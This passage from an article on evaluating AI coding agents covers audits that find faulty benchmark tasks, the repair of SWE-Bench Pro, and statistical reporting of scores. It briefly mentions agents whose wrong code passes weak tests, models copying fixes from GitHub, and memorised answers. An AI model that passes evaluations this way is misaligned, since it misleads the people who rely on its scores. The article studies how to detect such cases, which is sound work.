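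They also produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor warnings. Tu and colleagues spent just under an hour sorting the 272 findings that matched none of the experts' corrections, and found five likely faults that the experts had missed. In one, the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions, and all five models flagged it. Using several models is therefore worthwhile if someone has time to sort the results.

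Auto Benchmark Audit and BenchGuard perform similarly when they use the same model. With Claude Opus 4.6 on the BIXBench tasks, Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of the 24 problems and BenchGuard found 13. Letting an agent open files and run commands may help, but a difference of two problems is too small to show it.

*AgentSuite* (2026) describes COBA, which audits benchmarks for agents that use tools. It combines fixed rules with a language model's review to look for mismatches between the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. Its results closely matched those of expert reviewers on widely used agent benchmarks.

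Even a simple prompt can reveal important faults. In an informal audit of Terminal-Bench 2, a researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 the files for each task and asked it to rate how well the tests covered the task, from 1 to 5. Claude gave 15 of the 89 tasks a rating of 3 or lower. The researcher found real problems in ten of these, judged two false alarms, and lacked the expertise to judge the remaining three. Claude gave its lowest rating to `fix-git`, whose fault Auto Benchmark Audit later missed.

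*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) inspects successful runs instead of tasks. For each run that passed, an agent lists the requirements in the instruction and looks for any that the submitted code may violate. It then writes a test for each suspected violation. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the submitted code fails it. A reviewer agent then checks that the instruction requires the tested behaviour, and must ignore the reference solution when deciding this.

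In one task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, the agent had to make compressed data smaller. The submitted code cut off the end of the data, which made it unreadable. The original tests compared only the lengths, so the code passed.

TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 successful runs (34.4%) across five benchmarks, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The refuted share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. Almost two thirds of the successful runs came from DeepSWE, so the overall refuted share mostly reflects that benchmark. The standard is also strict, because a run fails if it violates any requirement of a long instruction.

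The full audit costs about $9 per run, judging by the savings Yao and colleagues report for a cheaper version. The cheaper version examines a few runs per task and applies the resulting tests to all the others. It found 72.4% of the runs the full audit had refuted, at 15.4% of the cost, but the full audit confirmed only 49.2% of the cheaper version's refutations. Many of the unconfirmed refutations involved requirements that the instruction left unclear. The cheaper version can help find weak tests, but a builder should check its verdicts before using them to change scores.

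Extra tests written before anyone looked at the runs caught only 13.4% of the refuted runs. Builders therefore need to look at real submissions to find false passes.

| Audit | What it inspects | Evidence for its findings |
|---|---|---|
| Auto Benchmark Audit | Task files, with or without agents' runs | Human review of a sample, and fixes that maintainers made independently |
| BenchGuard | Task files, in a single prompt | Confirmation by a benchmark's makers, and experts' corrections |
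| COBA | Links between request, tools, expected answer and scoring | Comparison with expert reviewers |
| Informal audit of Terminal-Bench 2 | Task files, mainly for test coverage | One researcher's judgement |
| TestJack | Runs that passed | Tests that the reference solution passes and the run fails, plus a reviewer agent |

The two approaches also move scores in opposite directions. Removing tasks with unfair tests raised scores by about 10 points, while checking successful runs lowered them by 17. Both corrections can be valid because a benchmark may reject some correct work and accept some wrong work. A builder who looks for only one kind of error may therefore make the benchmark's scores less accurate.

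### Requiring proof for every alleged error

Most of these audits depend on someone agreeing that a fault is real. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule, counting an alleged error only if somebody can reproduce it by running code. They apply this rule to SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub issues for training coding agents. The same faults matter there because its tests determine an agent's reward in training, just as a benchmark's tests determine its score.

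Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read every check in each task's fail-to-pass tests. If either model thought a check might reject a correct fix, each wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference solution on the disputed point, then ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected such a fix and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. The models reviewed and debated each other's fixes on 374 tasks, mostly ones where they disagreed or were unsure, and this cleared 171 tasks.

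Of the 2,001 tasks whose checks the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had tests that rejected a reasonable fix. Both models confirmed this for 963 of them.

Running the code proves that the tests reject the alternative fix, but a language model still judges whether that fix is reasonable. Two of the researchers therefore labelled some of the checks without seeing the verdicts. Of 45 flagged checks, both agreed that 33 (73%) required information that neither the issue nor the project supplied. Among 30 unflagged checks, one researcher found three such cases and the other found one. The verdicts are useful but imperfect, much like those of Auto Benchmark Audit.

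The study is also relevant to the worry that auditors flag whatever agents fail, because its auditing models never saw how often a task had been solved. In a sample of the original tasks, tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a small model failed in all eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it solved sometimes. Faulty tests are therefore much more common among unsolved tasks, and an auditor can find them without seeing the failures.

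Zhang and colleagues tried to repair faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue without revealing the solution. They accepted a repair only if two models found no leak and the repaired task passed the whole audit again. Only 184 of 588 repair attempts succeeded. On the repaired tasks, the small model passed 2.1 more of its eight attempts on average, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its passes from zero to seven. They removed the tasks they could not repair and released the other 1,087 as SWE-Gym-Verified. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than models trained on the original ones.

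They applied the same rule to false passes. Of 1,854 different patches that had passed, they proved 26.1% wrong by running an example that worked with both the original code and the reference solution but not with the patch. They could not determine whether another 37.3% were wrong. These patches came from a small model on a different set of tasks, but the result makes TestJack's 34.4% more believable.

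### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues used such findings to repair SWE-Bench Pro. An early automated audit flagged 387 of its 731 public tasks, and engineers revised these and repeated the audit until about 700 tasks passed.

Two further audits showed that this was not enough. In the first, an agent compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution, and a person reviewed the findings. This flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four agent set-ups attempted every task, and a judge model decided whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had missed, which brought the total needing a closer look to 200.

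Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review, or about two hours per flagged task. They worked in programming languages they use professionally and cited the exact lines that supported or contradicted each claim. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks. More than half of the rejected flags (26) claimed that the instruction gave away the solution, so the auditors were least reliable on that type of flag.

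The engineers never changed a test to match an instruction. If the tests required a behaviour that the instruction left out, the engineers added it to the instruction without describing how the reference solution achieves it. In one task, the agent must list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the tests require `Sample`, but the original instruction led agents to report `Sample.app`. The engineers repaired the instruction by adding that the agent must remove `.app`.

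A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, then solved the task from the edited instruction. The edit stayed only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This check can catch unclear wording that whoever wrote the edit misses because they already know what the tests require. But one engineer's success does not rule out other misreadings.

Of the 200 flagged tasks, the team repaired 68, left 43 unchanged and discarded 89. A final review of the whole set then led to many more changes. The released version has 642 tasks, 391 of them repaired:

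| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 200 flags account for only 68 of the 391 repaired tasks. Many of the other repairs only stop the grader from running irrelevant tests. But the final review also led to repairs of 94 tasks with unstated requirements, compared with 25 from confirmed flags. Passing an automated audit therefore doesn't establish that a task is sound.

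Different audits of the same benchmark can also give very different totals. Wang and colleagues found major issues in 85 of the 731 original tasks and minor issues in 142, OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken, and Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 66%. The totals differ partly because the audits define faults differently. For example, a grader that runs thousands of unrelated tests may be worth repairing even if it causes no trouble for months.

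### How the repair changed scores

Dan and colleagues do not report scores for the same systems on the old and new versions, so the effect on the ranking is unknown. They do show how results on individual tasks changed. One group of repairs changed the instructions for 27 tasks, 18 of which no system had solved. After the repairs, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18. Another fault had made the grader crash when an agent edited a file that the tests also changed. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs to this fault on the old version and none on the new one.

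Repairs can lower scores too. A separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, refined 102 tasks and blocked agents from finding the fixes online. According to Dan and colleagues, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 of its failures became passes.

Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, failing only four of 642. Each task has been solved by at least one leading system, which is good evidence that none is impossible. The grader may still accept wrong solutions. The engineers wrote no new tests apart from one added check, and they discarded only 33 tasks for having tests that were too weak. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, TestJack refuted 29.2% of the successful runs it examined. TestJack applies a stricter standard, but some of the solutions counted in the 99.4% are probably wrong.

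To better distinguish the best systems, Dan and colleagues also released a Hard set of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Tasks that models fail are more likely to be faulty, so experts reviewed the 54 candidates and removed three. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash score about the same on the other 591 tasks, but GPT-6 Astra solves 46 of the Hard tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 30. The top four systems' scores are still too close to rank them.

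### Repairing, releasing a new version or retiring a benchmark

A builder should run an automated audit before the first release, when repairs do not affect any published scores. After the release, every change that could alter a result needs a new version number, a list of the affected tasks and a plan for the old scores. How much work this takes depends on the fault.

| Fault | What to do | What happens to old results |
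|---|---|---|
| The grader makes mistakes on a clear task | Repair the grader | Grade the saved work again |
| The instruction omits a requirement | Add it, and have someone solve the task from the new text | Run the agents again on that task |
| A fair instruction would give away the solution | Discard the task | Recalculate scores without it |
| The agent can find the answer during the run | Remove the source | Run the agents again on the affected tasks |
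| Models have memorised the answers | Replace the tasks | Keep the old scores, marked as possibly contaminated |

Builders should therefore save each agent's final work as well as its score. They can then apply a corrected grader to the saved patches at almost no cost, instead of paying to repeat every run or leaving older systems out of the new ranking.

Discarding a task is the easiest repair, but it can change what the benchmark measures. If the faulty tasks are mostly long ones, for example, removing them leaves a benchmark of short tasks. The builder should compare the discarded tasks with the rest and write replacements if a whole type of work has disappeared. Users should not choose which flagged tasks to leave out. Wang and colleagues warn that a company could do this selectively to raise its own score.

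Before paying for a full repair, a builder can estimate how useful the repaired benchmark would be. Suppose the best model passes 450 of 500 tasks, and people examine 25 of its 50 failures and find that faulty tasks caused 20 of them. Faulty tasks then probably caused about 40 of the 50. The model would score about 98% on the repaired benchmark, assuming it passes the repaired tasks and few of its earlier passes were wrong. That leaves little room to compare the best models, so if that is the benchmark's purpose, the money is better spent on new tasks.

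A benchmark that no longer distinguishes between the best models may still distinguish between others. Smaller and open models score between 87.2% and 97.5% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, and their scores differ more on the Hard set. A company can also use the benchmark to help notice when an update has damaged its agent, because a failure on a task that every recent system solves deserves investigation. Dan and colleagues give both as reasons to keep using the benchmark.

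Repair cannot undo contamination, which was one of the reasons OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. When memorised answers may account for a large part of the score, the builder should retire the benchmark as a measure of new models, even if every task is now correct.

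## Reporting results with their uncertainty

Even if every task and grader is sound, a reader can't interpret a score of 71% without knowing what software the model worked with, how many times it attempted each task, and how much the score could change by chance.

### Thirteen items to publish

The last part of Zhu and colleagues' checklist has thirteen items on what a benchmark's makers should publish. The table sorts the items into five groups and shows, after each one, how many of the ten assessed benchmarks met it.

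| Group | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Openness | At least some of the tasks (10); the evaluation software (9); protection against contamination (3); a plan for updating the tasks (1) |
| Ability claimed | How the tasks relate to the ability (10); whether the score describes a model or a complete agent (10) |
| Known flaws | Steps taken to prevent and correct them (8); a discussion of their likely effect (6); a numerical estimate of that effect (3) |
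| Statistics | Confidence intervals or similar measures (1); advice on reading scores affected by flaws (2) |
| Baselines | Results for people or other non-AI methods (6); results for a trivial agent (1) |

Most benchmarks met the items that require only a link or a sentence, but few met those that require extra runs or analysis. Only Cybench and MLE-bench passed the item on advice, because the assessors found no serious flaws in them that called for advice.

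Zhu and colleagues wrote out all thirteen items for BIRD, the database benchmark, as an example of good reporting. They use the share of wrong reference queries, 11.65%, to lower the leading system's score from 74.9% to an estimated 69.1%. Publishing such an estimate is good practice, but this correction should probably have raised the score. It assumes that 11.65% of the passes and 11.65% of the failures are misgraded. However, a correct query usually fails against a wrong reference, and a wrong query seldom matches one, so most of the grading mistakes should be among the failures. If every task with a wrong reference counted as a failure, and the system did equally well on all tasks, its true rate would be 74.9 ÷ 0.8835 = 84.8%. A report should therefore explain whether each flaw raises or lowers the score.

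*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) had already proposed 46 criteria for AI benchmarks in general, from design to maintenance, including practical matters such as a licence and a contact person. Both *BetterBench* and the checklist call for a definition of the ability being tested, human results, and a trivial or random baseline. The checklist is narrower but adds a numerical estimate of the effect of known flaws, which is especially useful when grading is difficult.

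Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each criterion. The average was 5.6 for reporting statistical significance and 3.75 for providing a script that reproduces the published results. Fourteen of the 24 had neither repeated evaluations nor any reported uncertainty. All criteria have equal weight, so a missing licence lowers a benchmark's score as much as missing error bars do.

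### The margin of error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample of all the tasks it could have contained. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or 3.5 percentage points. A score of 60% on 89 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0, has a margin of 10.2 points, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 50% or as high as 70%.

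This margin covers only chance, not contamination, wrong answer keys or an unusual choice of tasks. It also assumes that the tasks are independent. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large on one reading test, where many questions share a passage. SWE-bench may need a similar adjustment because its tasks come from only 12 projects.

### Comparing two agents task by task

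Zhu and colleagues conclude that BIRD's leading system could rank anywhere from 1st to 13th because its interval overlaps those of the next twelve. Requiring intervals not to overlap is too strict a test of whether two systems differ. After their correction, the systems in 1st and 13th place score 69.1% and 64.6%, with margins of error of 2.3 and 2.4 points. The margin of error for the difference between them is √(2.3² + 2.4²) = 3.3 points, which is less than the 4.5-point gap between their scores.

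When two agents attempt the same tasks, a comparison can be more precise still. Suppose agent A passes 400 of 500 tasks and agent B passes 385:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 375 | 25 |
| **A fails** | 10 | 90 |

If we treat the two scores as separate samples, A's lead is 3 points with a margin of 5.1, so it could be due to chance. But the agents get the same result on 465 tasks, and only the other 35 can show which is better. The standard error of the paired difference is

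√((35/500 − 0.03²) ÷ 500) = 0.0118.

The margin is now 2.3 points, and A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain comes from removing the effect of task difficulty, which both agents share. Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired difference and its standard error. Builders should also publish each agent's result on every task, because readers can't calculate a paired difference from two averages.

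### Why repeated runs are not new tasks

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On an expense task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work with business software, one Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models, each with two kinds of agent software. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make output less random.

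Repeating the runs reduces this variation, but it doesn't add tasks. Suppose the 89 tasks of a benchmark range evenly from ones the agent never solves to ones it always solves. Miller's formulas then give these margins:

| Runs per task | Correct margin | Margin if each run counts as a new task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 points | 10.4 points |
| 5 | 7.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Unlimited | 6.0 points | 0 |

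Mistakenly counting five runs of 89 tasks as 445 separate tasks gives a margin of error of 4.6 points, which is smaller than the correct margin would be even with unlimited runs. The correct method averages the runs for each task, then calculates the standard error from the 89 averages.

The number of runs should depend on the size of the improvement a builder wants to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis in which detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. These figures match a standard calculation for comparing two agents, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points and an 80% chance of detecting the gain. They apply to improvement on the benchmark's 500 tasks. To show that the gain extends to other tasks, a builder may also need more tasks.

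### Success at least once and success every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a task that an agent solves 80% of the time, with three independent attempts:

- pass@3 = 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%
- pass^3 = 0.8³ = 51.2%

Pass@k is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one. Pass^k is better for an agent that works unsupervised, such as one that issues refunds.

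A reader can't work out either measure from an average score. An agent that solves each task 80% of the time averages 80%, and so does one that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. But the first agent's pass^3 is 51.2%, while the second's is 80%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures models' consistency on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It has 136 families of four similar questions. Each of the 18 models answered every question six times, and the paper uses these answers to estimate the chance of getting four attempts right on one question and on all four questions in a family. The models answer without tools, so the benchmark isn't agentic, but an agentic benchmark could use the same measures.

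| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | Four attempts at all four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Most of the drop comes from adding variants of a question rather than from repeating the same one. Much of it also follows from multiplying probabilities. If Gemini 4 Carbon's results on the four questions in a family were independent, it would get all four right 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of the time, close to the 80.5% it achieved. A report should therefore give the number of attempts and variants, since increasing either one lowers the score.

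The results probably overstate how often these models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed. People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people answered the first question in each family, and all four were right in only 63% of families.

### Harness details that change a score

Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent software, but several other settings matter too.

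The memory available to a container can affect an agent's benchmark score. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no cap than with strict limits, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks. Up to three times the recommended resources, the change in score was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway.

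Beyond that level, agents could use methods that had been impossible. In one task, some models begin by installing large data analysis packages, which uses up the memory under tight limits. Others write the mathematical code themselves and need much less memory. The limit therefore affects which approach succeeds. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends reporting both a container's guaranteed memory and the memory limit at which the system shuts it down. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, even larger leads can be due to chance.

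A time limit can penalise a slow model that would have finished correctly. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task an eight-hour limit so that the leading models rarely or never run out of time. Token limits also matter, because some models reason at much greater length than others. On the leaderboard run, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and sometimes exceeded its output limit, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

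Testers can often set how much a model reasons, and this can change its score. On Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at high effort. A small change to a prompt can also affect results. In one family of spatial questions, the models failed 78 of 108 attempts at one version and 11 of 324 at the other three combined.

Tools can raise a score for the wrong reason, as when a model copied fixes from GitHub on SWE-Bench Pro, so a report should list every tool the model could use and any internet access it had.

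Scores from different versions of a benchmark may not be comparable either. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that the repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed the agents' ranking (rank correlation 0.958). Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions so that users know what to do with old results. If the first number changes, they should rerun the agents; if the second changes, they should regrade the saved work; and if only the third changes, they can keep the old scores.

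### What twelve benchmark papers disclosed

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differ by about ten points. The reports used different agent software, and neither gave enough detail to show whether the scores were comparable.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks, along with their public code. One auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in five areas: the benchmark's identity, the harness, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The older benchmarks' scores leave out the harness. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA scored 0.20.

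None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or identified its container by a digest, a fingerprint calculated from the container's contents. Several gave only a tag, a name that someone can later attach to a different container. The audit also checks for the date of each run, because a company can serve a new model under an old name.

Twelve papers are a small sample, and the auditor had only the abstract and public code for two of them. The scoring also seems inconsistent. MBPP, an older programming benchmark, received full marks for cost because it reported the computing used in training, while SWE-bench received none for similar information. The gap between the two groups is therefore less certain than the finding that the agent papers left out costs and digests.

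The harness scores average 0.44, and leaving them out would lower the agent papers' overall average to 0.36. These scores therefore don't help explain why the overall average is low, contrary to what Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest. They also recommend having the harness record these details automatically on every run, which is more practical than asking people to reconstruct them later.

### A reporting template

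The following template describes an invented benchmark, DepotBench, and two invented agents.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | DepotBench 1.2.0, all 200 tasks, grader 1.2.0 |
| Ability claimed | Finding and correcting errors in a warehouse's stock records; does not cover dealing with suppliers |
| What the score describes | A model together with its agent software |
| Access | 40 tasks and all software public; 160 tasks private; 50 new tasks each year |
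| Models and dates | Agent A: Model X, high reasoning effort; Agent B: Model Y, high reasoning effort; both run 3–6 November 2026 with default temperature |
| Agent software and prompts | OpenClerk 3.1 for both agents; full prompts published |
| Tools | Command line and spreadsheet program; no internet |
| Limits per run | 60 minutes, 150 actions, 2 million tokens |
| Container | Digest published; 4 GB of memory guaranteed, shutdown at 12 GB |
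| Runs | 5 per task, 1,000 per agent; 6 runs repeated after a server fault |
| Average score, 95% interval | A: 71.0% ± 5.4 points; B: 66.0% ± 5.6 points |
| Paired difference | A leads by 5.0 ± 3.4 points |
| At least one success in 3 attempts | A: 81.1%; B: 76.4% |
| Success in all 3 attempts | A: 59.8%; B: 54.2% |
| Agent A's 290 failures | 214 wrong results, 41 timeouts, 27 tool errors, 8 refusals |
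| Grading errors | People checked 100 of A's passes and 100 of its failures and found 2 wrong passes and 3 wrong fails; A's corrected score is about 70.5% |
| Known flaws | 3 tasks have a second valid answer that the grader rejects; this could lower a score by up to 1.5 points |
| Baselines | Idle agent 0%; reference solutions 100%; warehouse clerks 88% ± 9 points on 50 tasks |
| Cost per run | A: $0.62; B: $0.35 |
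| How to read the result | A is probably better than B at this kind of work, but it fails too often to correct records without review |
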